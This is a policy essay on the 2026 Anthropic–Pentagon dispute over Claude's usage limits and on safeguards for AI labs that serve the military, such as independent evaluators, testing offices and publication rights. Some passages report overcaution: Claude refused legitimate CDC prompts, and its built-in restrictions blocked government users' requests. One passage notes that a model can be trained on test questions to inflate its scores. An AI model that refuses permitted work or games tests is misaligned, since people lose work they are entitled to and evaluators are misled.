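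U.S. defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The journalist Jack Poulson traces the company's work with the CIA to at least late 2023. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. By March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) against the government, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

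Google, OpenAI and xAI have since agreed to put their models on classified networks. OpenAI's agreement also lets it send engineers to work alongside military users, including at the commands that run operations. The company also has a separate $3.5 million contract with U.S. Cyber Command. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

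This list is surely incomplete. The government redacted many of the documents it gave The Intercept, and by September the only classified-network agreement it had released was OpenAI's.

### How much the Pentagon pays

An agreement's ceiling is the most the government can spend under it, and actual spending may be far lower. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, it committed only about $2 million of the $200 million ceiling.

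The table shows how much the full ceiling would matter to three of the labs if the Pentagon spent it all in one year. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Company | Revenue | $200 million as a share | Defense income on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $19 billion, annualized, March 2026 | 1.1% | More than $150 million a year expected, about 0.8% |
| OpenAI | Roughly $50 billion, annualized, July 2026 | 0.4% | $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, no total available |
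| Google's parent, Alphabet | Just over $400 billion, 2025 | 0.05% | No figure available |

The figure for Anthropic's revenue comes from Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic shakes off Pentagon beef* (2026). The figure for its defense income is an estimate by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, in a court declaration reported in Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. He included expected contracts, so the company had probably received less. Its $200 million agreement also ran for two years, which halves its share of annual revenue.

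The OpenAI figure is a rougher estimate. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Particle News put Anthropic's at $47 billion around the start of June, which leaves about half for OpenAI. Anthropic was growing quickly, so OpenAI's share may have been a little less than half by July.

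xAI is harder to compare because it has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX launches satellites for the military, so the Pentagon is a much more important customer for the parent company than xAI's own contract would suggest.

The Pentagon provided roughly 1% of Anthropic's revenue and about 35% of RAND's outside income, so Anthropic should have found it much easier than RAND to risk displeasing the Pentagon.

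### The dispute over Claude's permitted uses

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought existing law did not account for how much AI could learn about Americans from their data. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing military expertise. Anthropic's objection was also partly moral, since it said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon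 switch to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no vendor would hold veto power over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained about how the department would get exceptions. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed one. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

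The Pentagon's best argument is that it should make the final decision after hearing technical advice. When the Aerospace Corporation thinks a satellite will fail, its engineers tell the Air Force, which can launch it anyway. Anthropic gave the Pentagon similar technical advice about Claude, but also wanted a contract requiring the Pentagon to follow that advice. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for military operations.

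Anthropic could answer that it was selling a product, and that a seller can refuse to supply its product for a job it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could then buy from someone else. Amodei had offered to part on those terms.

Instead, on February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that it is essential enough to justify forcing Anthropic to supply it. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

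### How a small customer threatened billions

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Within about a week, Anthropic was also losing its other federal business. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had suspended access to Claude, and the Treasury and several other departments had cut it off or begun to.

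The larger threat was losing customers who were government contractors. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would also have applied to Amazon and Google, which sell computing to both Anthropic and the Pentagon. The formal letter was narrower, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered their use of Claude only when it was directly part of Pentagon contracts.

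Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be about 13 times the defense income that Ramasamy expected to lose, and more than 10% of annualized revenue in March. The company was asking a court for protection, so it had reason to emphasize the danger. Its annualized revenue more than tripled from February to June, but a judge blocked the measures on March 26, so this growth doesn't show that Anthropic could have withstood a full boycott.

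The government has other ways to apply pressure. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, and RAND's experience in 1971 suggests that it could withdraw that clearance. Washington can also regulate the labs' commercial products. In June, during another standoff over a government order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such orders could have a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in the same way.

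Anthropic has also filed confidentially to go public, and its prospectus will need to disclose the Pentagon dispute as a risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. An official can therefore worry investors without canceling another contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two supply chain laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under one of the two laws.

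Much of her reasoning relied on the government's own documents. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, but Anthropic showed with uncontradicted evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

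That email is awkward for the Pentagon, because officials don't usually try to close a deal with someone they suspect of sabotage. It suggests that Michael thought a contract could solve the problem of the restrictions, though his concerns about them may have been sincere.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the second law. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, describing Anthropic's potential loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government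 users asked. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored more AI regulation.

Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. They differ on whether the Pentagon can call a company a security risk after a disagreement like this one, and on whether it was punishing speech. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make other contractors more cautious. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

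On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

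### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Whatever the courts decide, the Pentagon has largely stopped using Anthropic. Its technology chief said in September that 90% of its classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October.

Collbohm could defy the Air Force in 1962 because RAND was hard to replace. Anthropic's model proved much easier to replace, even though it was the only frontier model on the classified networks in February 2026. OpenAI reportedly finalized its own classified agreement on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and Google and xAI soon followed.

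Anthropic regained some bargaining power when it had a model its customers couldn't easily get elsewhere. In April it announced Mythos, which has advanced cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June other agencies were asking for it too, but the White House had not told them whether they could have it.

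### Usage policies and refusals

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. A lab can sue a customer that breaks the policy or stop supplying the model, but only if it learns of the violation. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or use technical means to enforce its limits. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

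A lab can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which works even if nobody at the company is watching. These refusals can block legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit also counted refusals in favor of the Pentagon's designation. Two documents obtained by The Intercept show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term.

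OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* points out that the contract would permit surveillance or weapons uses that existing law and Pentagon policy allow, and legal experts told Fortune (2026) that the law may not fully cover large-scale analysis of Americans' data. Within days OpenAI published revised language on domestic surveillance, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully judge the result because the government redacted the entire oversight section from the copy it released.

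A lab can also rewrite its own policy when a new customer appears. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. Google withdrew that promise in 2025.

### Public benefit status and the governing bodies

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty gives a board some protection if shareholders sue over a refused contract, but it doesn't require the board to refuse one. A citizen worried about surveillance could not sue to enforce the duty, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can do so.

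Boards of ordinary companies also have wide discretion to turn down a customer, especially one that provides 1% of revenue. Public benefit status would help more if the refusal put billions at risk, as Anthropic said refusing the Pentagon did. No shareholder appears to have tested this in court over the dispute.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which RAND's president once served, has more direct power. Its trustees own no shares for their own profit, but the trust holds special stock that lets it elect a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. The trust could replace directors who were too eager to please the Pentagon. Anthropic's published description mentions no veto over particular contracts, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Public accounts of the dispute describe Amodei and his executives making the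 decisions, and none appears to mention a vote by the trust. Investors may dislike the structure, which could lower the price at which Anthropic sells shares, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's operating company, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. In principle, the foundation could stop a military deployment that the committee considered unsafe. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be overruling their own decisions. There is no public sign that the foundation slowed OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed".

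The foundation's predecessor, OpenAI's nonprofit, used its power once, in a dispute unrelated to defense. In November 2023 its board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

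## Which safeguards could work for an AI lab

Altman's quick return to OpenAI showed that formal authority over a lab's decisions is not enough to protect those decisions. The safeguards at RAND, Aerospace and the universities also worked only under certain conditions, such as having a customer that could not easily go elsewhere. Few writers have compared AI labs with these organizations in detail, so most of the comparisons here have to be inferred from the organizations' history.

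### Four decisions under pressure

Suppose a lab supplies an intelligence agency with a model that summarizes intercepted messages, and the lab's engineers find that its summaries sometimes describe a meeting between two people that the messages don't mention. The lab has to decide whether the model is safe enough to deploy, which uses to refuse (such as choosing whom to arrest), whom to tell about the fault, and whether to stop supplying the model if the agency ignores the warning.

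Investors and commercial customers will usually want the lab to release a model quickly, whatever the agency thinks. The agency will object most to a refusal. The lab may prefer to keep the fault quiet because it is embarrassing, and the agency may prefer the same because its work is secret, so disclosure probably needs the most protection.

The strength of the lab's claim to decide for itself also depends on the question. Its engineers can measure how often the model's summaries include a meeting that never happened, and no general or senator should be able to change that number. Whether the agency should accept one false meeting in 500 summaries depends partly on the alternatives, such as tired human analysts who also make mistakes, and officials know more about those alternatives than the lab does.

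### How a lab differs from a center

RAND has no shareholders, but Anthropic does. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $13 billion, which is 65 times the ceiling of the company's original Pentagon agreement. Anthropic's managers may therefore worry more about how investors would react to a delayed release than about losing a military contract.

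A lab also has to judge its own product. RAND's analysts could tell the Air Force that a bomber was a poor buy without hurting RAND's sales, but a lab that reports a serious fault in its model is criticizing the main thing it sells. A lab can't remove this conflict by diversifying its customers, so the conflict is the most important difference between RAND and a lab for judging whether a model is safe.

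Rival suppliers matter more when a lab refuses a use, because the customer can turn to one of them, as the Pentagon did.

The lack of a long-term, noncompetitive contract probably matters least for an AI lab. The research centers need such contracts partly because they have little other income. A lab with a two-year agreement has less time to earn an agency's trust, but the agency also has less influence over the lab because it provides so little of the lab's revenue.

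### Freedom to study and publish

Wohlstetter could replace the Air Force's question about bomber bases with a better one because the Air Force was paying for a program of research rather than specific reports. An AI lab has more freedom to choose its questions. It pays for its own research, so the Pentagon can't stop it from testing whether a model misleads its users.

A lab's managers decide which tests to run, how much computing power the safety researchers get and who sees the results. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI had fired three employees, one of whom believed it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That employee's account is one side of a dispute and may be wrong, but colleagues who believe it will be more careful about what they write.

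The universities that rejected the Pentagon's publication limits in 1984 did so before accepting the money. A lab could likewise insist, before it signs, on the right to publish faults in its underlying model while keeping secret how the agency uses it. The lab would have a better argument for this right than most defense contractors, because millions of civilians may rely on nearly the same model. The agency could fairly ask for time to protect itself before publication, since a published fault might show an enemy how to exploit it. A fixed delay of perhaps 90 days would give it that time, but an open-ended review would let it suppress the finding.

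Even a good publication clause fails if the lab avoids looking for faults, and the lab has a reason to avoid it because a bad result can delay a sale. The lab would need to commit to running a set list of tests on each model and reporting the results. Preferably, outsiders would write the list.

### Many customers

RAND's civilian clients protect it because an angry general can't give them orders. By share of income, a large lab has far more protection than RAND, but in 2026 the government also threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies. A rough estimate of this exposure is:

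share of revenue lost = d + (b × c)

Here d is the share of the lab's revenue that comes directly from the government, b is the share from businesses that also work for the government, and c is the fraction of that business revenue the lab loses under pressure. If d is 1%, b is 30% and c is one-third (all invented figures), the lab loses 11% of its revenue, although only 1% came directly from the government.

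Before the Pentagon formally imposed its supply chain label, Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) warned that the label could effectively force Anthropic out of the defense technology market, because contractors such as Amazon Web Services, Palantir and Anduril relied on Claude. A lab can lower b by finding customers with no government work. Courts and Congress can lower c by limiting what officials may demand of contractors.

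A wide range of customers gives an AI lab much less protection from pressure when it decides to delay a release. RAND's sponsors rarely all want the same answer to the same question, but a lab's customers may all want the release. A hospital and an air force may disagree about surveillance, but both probably want a more capable model soon, and both can buy one from a rival.

### Access to secrets

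RAND needed classified records to do its studies, whereas a lab can build a model without them. But unless the lab has some access, it will have the same trouble Anthropic had checking whether the customer is keeping to the lab's limits, and it won't see where the model makes mistakes.

A lab could have a few cleared employees review samples of the classified work. The engineers OpenAI can send to work alongside military users might also notice problems, although their main job is to make the product succeed. Neither group could freely tell uncleared colleagues what it had seen. The agency could also end their access, and RAND's experience in 1971 suggests that a contractor might need influential supporters to get it back.

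It would be safer to give the job to someone whose access doesn't depend on the office using the model. For example, the Pentagon's inspector general could examine the records and tell the lab only whether the office had kept to the agreed uses and what kinds of errors had occurred. But presidents can remove inspectors general, so this arrangement would offer more protection against a program manager than against the White House.

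### Advice and sales

Aerospace could criticize TRW's antenna freely because it earned nothing from the satellite. A lab can't create that kind of independence by moving its safety researchers to a subsidiary, as TRW's experience with Space Technology Laboratories showed. A complete split would also be awkward, because safety researchers need early access to new models and often help train them.

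The lab could instead supply its test results, known failures and opinions, and leave the final judgment of what they mean to an adviser with no stake in the outcome. Agencies could then read a lab's safety report as they already read a manufacturer's specifications for its own product.

Agencies should be even more careful about asking labs how much AI to adopt, which the Pentagon did in its 2025 agreements with four companies. The Pentagon could at least have an independent adviser compare the companies' answers. The adviser would also need to be able to run its own tests, because a comparison wouldn't reveal an inconvenient result that every lab left out.

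### Charters and periodic review

A sponsor that reviews its own research center may mistake deference for good service. A lab with a public-interest charter has almost the opposite problem, which is that people close to the company judge whether it is serving the public. Anthropic's trustees, who don't own shares for their own profit, are better placed than most directors to make that judgment. But they would have to use their power over the board, possibly against the wishes of many new public shareholders.

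Hashim (2026) doubts that a safety mission will win such conflicts. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, he argues that a draft law the company circulated in Congress was weaker than a competing bill and read as if business interests had prevailed. Anthropic may instead have thought that only a modest bill could pass. An outsider can't tell from the charter which explanation is right.

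The five-year gap between the centers' reviews would also be too long for a lab that may release several models in one year. Reviewers should check at each major release whether anyone changed a safety finding after an executive or customer complained. They would need early drafts and private interviews with researchers. If the company chose the reviewers or could keep their report private, the review would probably become a compliance audit like the ones IDA could have passed in 2005.

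### Leaving

Collbohm's threat to close RAND worked because the Air Force needed RAND and believed him. A large AI lab can afford to lose a national security customer more easily than RAND could, so its threat to leave is believable, but the customer may not mind much if it leaves.

Suppose an agency wants a dangerous use and can approach four labs, each with an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is:

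0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

So the agency has a 59% chance of finding a supplier, even though each lab is quite likely to refuse. Labs that compete for the same contract may be less likely to refuse than this estimate assumes. A lab in this situation can turn down the work but usually can't prevent another lab from doing it. MIT, for example, gave up Draper Laboratory, but this didn't stop the Trident missile.

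Being hard to replace would make a lab's threat to leave effective, but it also gives officials a reason to stop the lab from leaving. Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* argues that the government applies this kind of pressure only when it relies on a tool and can't easily replace it, which fits Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude.

The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) concludes that companies with principles need rules so that they don't have to stand alone. A law that applied to every supplier would do this best. The labs could also publish a common standard for tasks that current models can't do reliably, though an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer might raise antitrust problems.

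A lab should also make it easy for itself to withdraw from a contract without causing harm. The contract could require the lab to keep the deployed version running for, say, six months after it withdrew. The lab would lose some bargaining power, but officials would have less reason to suspect it of threatening to disrupt a military operation to get its way.

### Who should decide on lawful military use

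Safeguards that help a lab resist its government can also take decisions away from voters. Leamer (2026) made this argument in *The Washington Times*, writing that elected leaders and their appointees bear responsibility for the use of force, while contractors don't answer to voters. Companies had no veto over how the military used radar, jet engines and GPS. In the negotiations with Anthropic, Emil Michael argued that the government should have the final say, according to an unnamed person familiar with the talks cited by *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026).

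According to Opinio Juris, officials also argued that Anthropic's conditions were unrealistic because military operations take place in gray areas.

Much of this objection is right. Nobody elected Amodei, and another chief executive could use the same independence to abandon an ally for commercial reasons. The objection also gets stronger as a lab becomes harder to replace, because if only one company can supply a critical capability, its refusal may decide the matter for the whole country.

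In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he held to Anthropic's two exceptions. The ban on fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability, which a supplier should know more about than its customer. His case against mass domestic surveillance depended more on his view that it would undermine democratic values. Many voters may share that view, but building a good model doesn't give a company special authority to decide the question for them.

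A company still doesn't take a decision away from voters by declining to sell something. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* treats the dispute as an ordinary procurement disagreement, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. Leamer himself says the Pentagon should turn to other innovators if Silicon Valley won't cooperate. His point about radar and jet engines is a stronger objection to limits that still apply after delivery, which officers may run into during an operation.

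CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* points out that the Pentagon seldom faced this problem when it built critical technology itself or tightly controlled production. The Pentagon's new suppliers have shareholders around the world and their own policies.

"Lawful use" also gives officials a lot of discretion. Government lawyers interpret the law for secret programs, and voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. Leamer wants the debate to happen in Congress as well as in the executive branch, and Congress could settle both of Anthropic's exceptions by passing a law. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes the dispute as a sign of gridlock.

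Legality may also be too low a standard. The Internet Governance Project worries that flexible policies on military AI will erode human judgment in ways that are hard to see. For example, an analyst who approves hundreds of a model's suggestions a day may stop checking them without anyone breaking a law.

The objection is strong when a lab wants to control policy, but it doesn't justify pressing a lab to change its findings. An official can properly overrule a warning that a model invents meetings, but only if the warning reaches her unaltered. A lab that wants to refuse certain uses should name them before it signs a contract and keep the list short. It should let the government buy elsewhere, and the government should settle for doing so. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications" (Breaking Defense, 2026), so even he accepted some limits.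 He and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how broad the limits should be and who should set them.

### Writing the tests, then bidding

Suppose a defense agency wants a model that finds threats in intercepted messages and summarizes them. The agency pays a lab to help write the test standards, then invites bids for a large contract. The same lab bids with its own model, which could create all three kinds of conflict of interest.

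The lab gets unequal access to information if it sees the agency's sample messages or other companies' results. This is a bigger problem for AI than for most products. A turbine maker that learns the test conditions still has to build a better turbine, but a lab can train its model on the test questions, perhaps by accident, and get a high score without making the model much more useful.

The lab may also bias the ground rules. Imagine that its model finds 95% of the threats and writes accurate summaries 96% of the time. A rival's model finds 90% and is accurate 99% of the time. The choice of weights decides which model wins:

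| Weight on finding threats | Weight on accurate summaries | Lab's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 95.3 | 92.7 |
| 30% | 70% | 95.7 | 96.3 |

The lab's engineers could honestly prefer the weights in the top row. They may have spent two years improving the model's ability to find threats because they believed this ability mattered most.

If the agency later asks the lab to score the bids, or to say whether a failed test was important, the lab's objectivity is impaired because it is judging its own model. These remedies would work in different ways:

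| Remedy | Unequal access | Biased ground rules | Impaired objectivity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall inside the lab | Helps if it also separates the people who train the model | Little effect | Little effect | Outsiders can't easily check it |
| Separate nonprofit evaluator writes and scores the tests | Removes the advantage if the questions stay secret | Removes most of the lab's influence | Removes the supplier's stake | Money, time and some expertise |
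| Bar on bidding | Protects this competition but not later ones | Removes most of the incentive | Removes most of the incentive | The agency loses a possible supplier |

The cleanest remedy for a conflict of interest over a single contract is to bar the lab that advises on it from bidding. The bar would have to cover sales through partners, since the Pentagon first used Claude Gov on other companies' platforms. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, so the agency would lose about a fifth of its potential bidders, and the best lab would probably refuse to advise so that it could still bid.

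The nonprofit evaluator looks like the best choice. Every lab could comment on the draft standards in writing, the evaluator would keep the final questions secret, and all the labs could bid. If the agency badly needs one lab's engineers to write the tests, it should bar that lab from the contract. If it uses an "other transaction" again, it may have to write that exclusion into the agreement.

The evaluator also needs money. If it depends on the labs for fees, it may go easy on them. But critics will question its motives if it depends on one foundation, as they did with RAND's work on AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have already attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

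*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that labs pay fees into a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to labs, so that no lab could choose the auditor most likely to approve its model. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has moved faster, giving developers of frontier models until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This offers less protection, because an auditor that a lab hires may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

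### Moving the judgment outside the lab

Other proposals would give the government or its research centers more say over whether models are safe. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a voluntary, classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standards, and its director decides which models meet them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. She wants existing defense research centers, such as Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's, to run the tests.

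The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC to evaluate AI models.

The Commerce Department already has a small testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified settings before deployment, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies.

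| Option | Who oversees the evaluators | Yearly cost | Who makes the final decision | Possible start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing defense FFRDCs | Defense Department | $30–75 million at first, then $20–50 million | Director of the NSA | Under existing contracts |
| New Commerce FFRDC | Commerce Department | A few tens of millions for a small version | Commerce officials, on the center's advice | About 18 months after announcement |
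| CAISI | Commerce Department | $10 million | The companies, under voluntary agreements | Already operating |
| Evaluators inside companies | Commerce Department | No figure available | Commerce Secretary, who could block a model | Mostly 18 months after the bill became law |

#### Federally funded centers

An FFRDC would be well protected from the labs' influence because it couldn't take their money. Liu says such centers would therefore have no stake in the result. They also already have secure buildings and experience handling suppliers' secrets.

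That is true of the labs' money but not the sponsor's. Under her plan, which the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* sets out in full, the centers would send classified reports to their sponsoring agency, the Defense Department. The department also buys the models and has spent much of 2026 in court with one of the developers. It would oversee the people testing a model even if it badly wanted that model or wanted to discredit its developer.

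The reports would show whether a model exceeded each threshold, fell short or was "undetermined." Evaluators need the "undetermined" category when results are uncertain, but it would also give the NSA's director the most room to choose a convenient answer. The director could also define the tests so narrowly that an accurate result missed the main danger, much as the Pentagon asked IDA only about savings on the F-22. Unless Congress raised the limit on staff-years or exempted the work, AI testing might displace other defense studies.

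Commerce would be a better sponsor because it isn't a major military customer. Congress's ban on new defense centers wouldn't block a center sponsored by Commerce either. Under the proposal, researchers would be free to publish. The proposal also says FFRDC pay could help with recruitment, since new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal cap, and it notes past problems at FFRDCs, including micromanagement and weak reviews before renewal. A new center would still depend on Commerce for nearly all its money, so the right to publish should be in its sponsoring agreement from the start.

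#### The government's own testing office

One advantage of CAISI is that it already exists. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a rule requiring tests before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to run them. Split among five labs, CAISI's $10 million annual budget would be about $2 million each.

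CAISI's independence from the president is the larger problem. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISI had lost two directors since April and had stopped publishing its findings. Being closer to the White House might bring it more money and influence, but would leave it fewer ways to report faults in a model the president admires.

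In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing AI models but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without published rules, a lab can't easily show that officials are treating it worse than a rival.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them, even internally. Testing this early would let evaluators find problems while engineers could still fix them. The policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes similar examiners and compares them to Pentagon inspectors who work inside weapons plants. Amodei has also called for independent evaluators inside labs.

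An evaluator who spends years in one company may start to see its problems as its engineers do, or hope to work there. Congress could reduce these risks by requiring evaluators to rotate among labs and limiting the jobs they could take afterward. Rotating evaluators would still be better able than outsiders to notice that a lab had skipped a test that might embarrass it.

The draft offers less protection against political pressure. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, who could block a dangerous model. In another dispute like the one with Anthropic, power over releases would put much more pressure on a lab than canceling a contract. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises due process and describes the emergency power as a response to "serious and immediate danger." For this protection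 to work, the final bill should require written technical reasons for blocking a model and allow a quick appeal to a court.

Two competing bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would use independent verification organizations instead of having the government test models itself. This would give the president less direct influence over the testing, but the organizations' funding would raise the same questions as any nonprofit evaluator's. None of the three proposals is law.

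California proposed its own independent monitors for AI labs in November. They would answer to the state rather than the federal government, which buys military AI, so a president could not simply order them to drop a finding. But they would probably see only the civilian versions of the models, because the Pentagon would decide whether they could see the classified ones.
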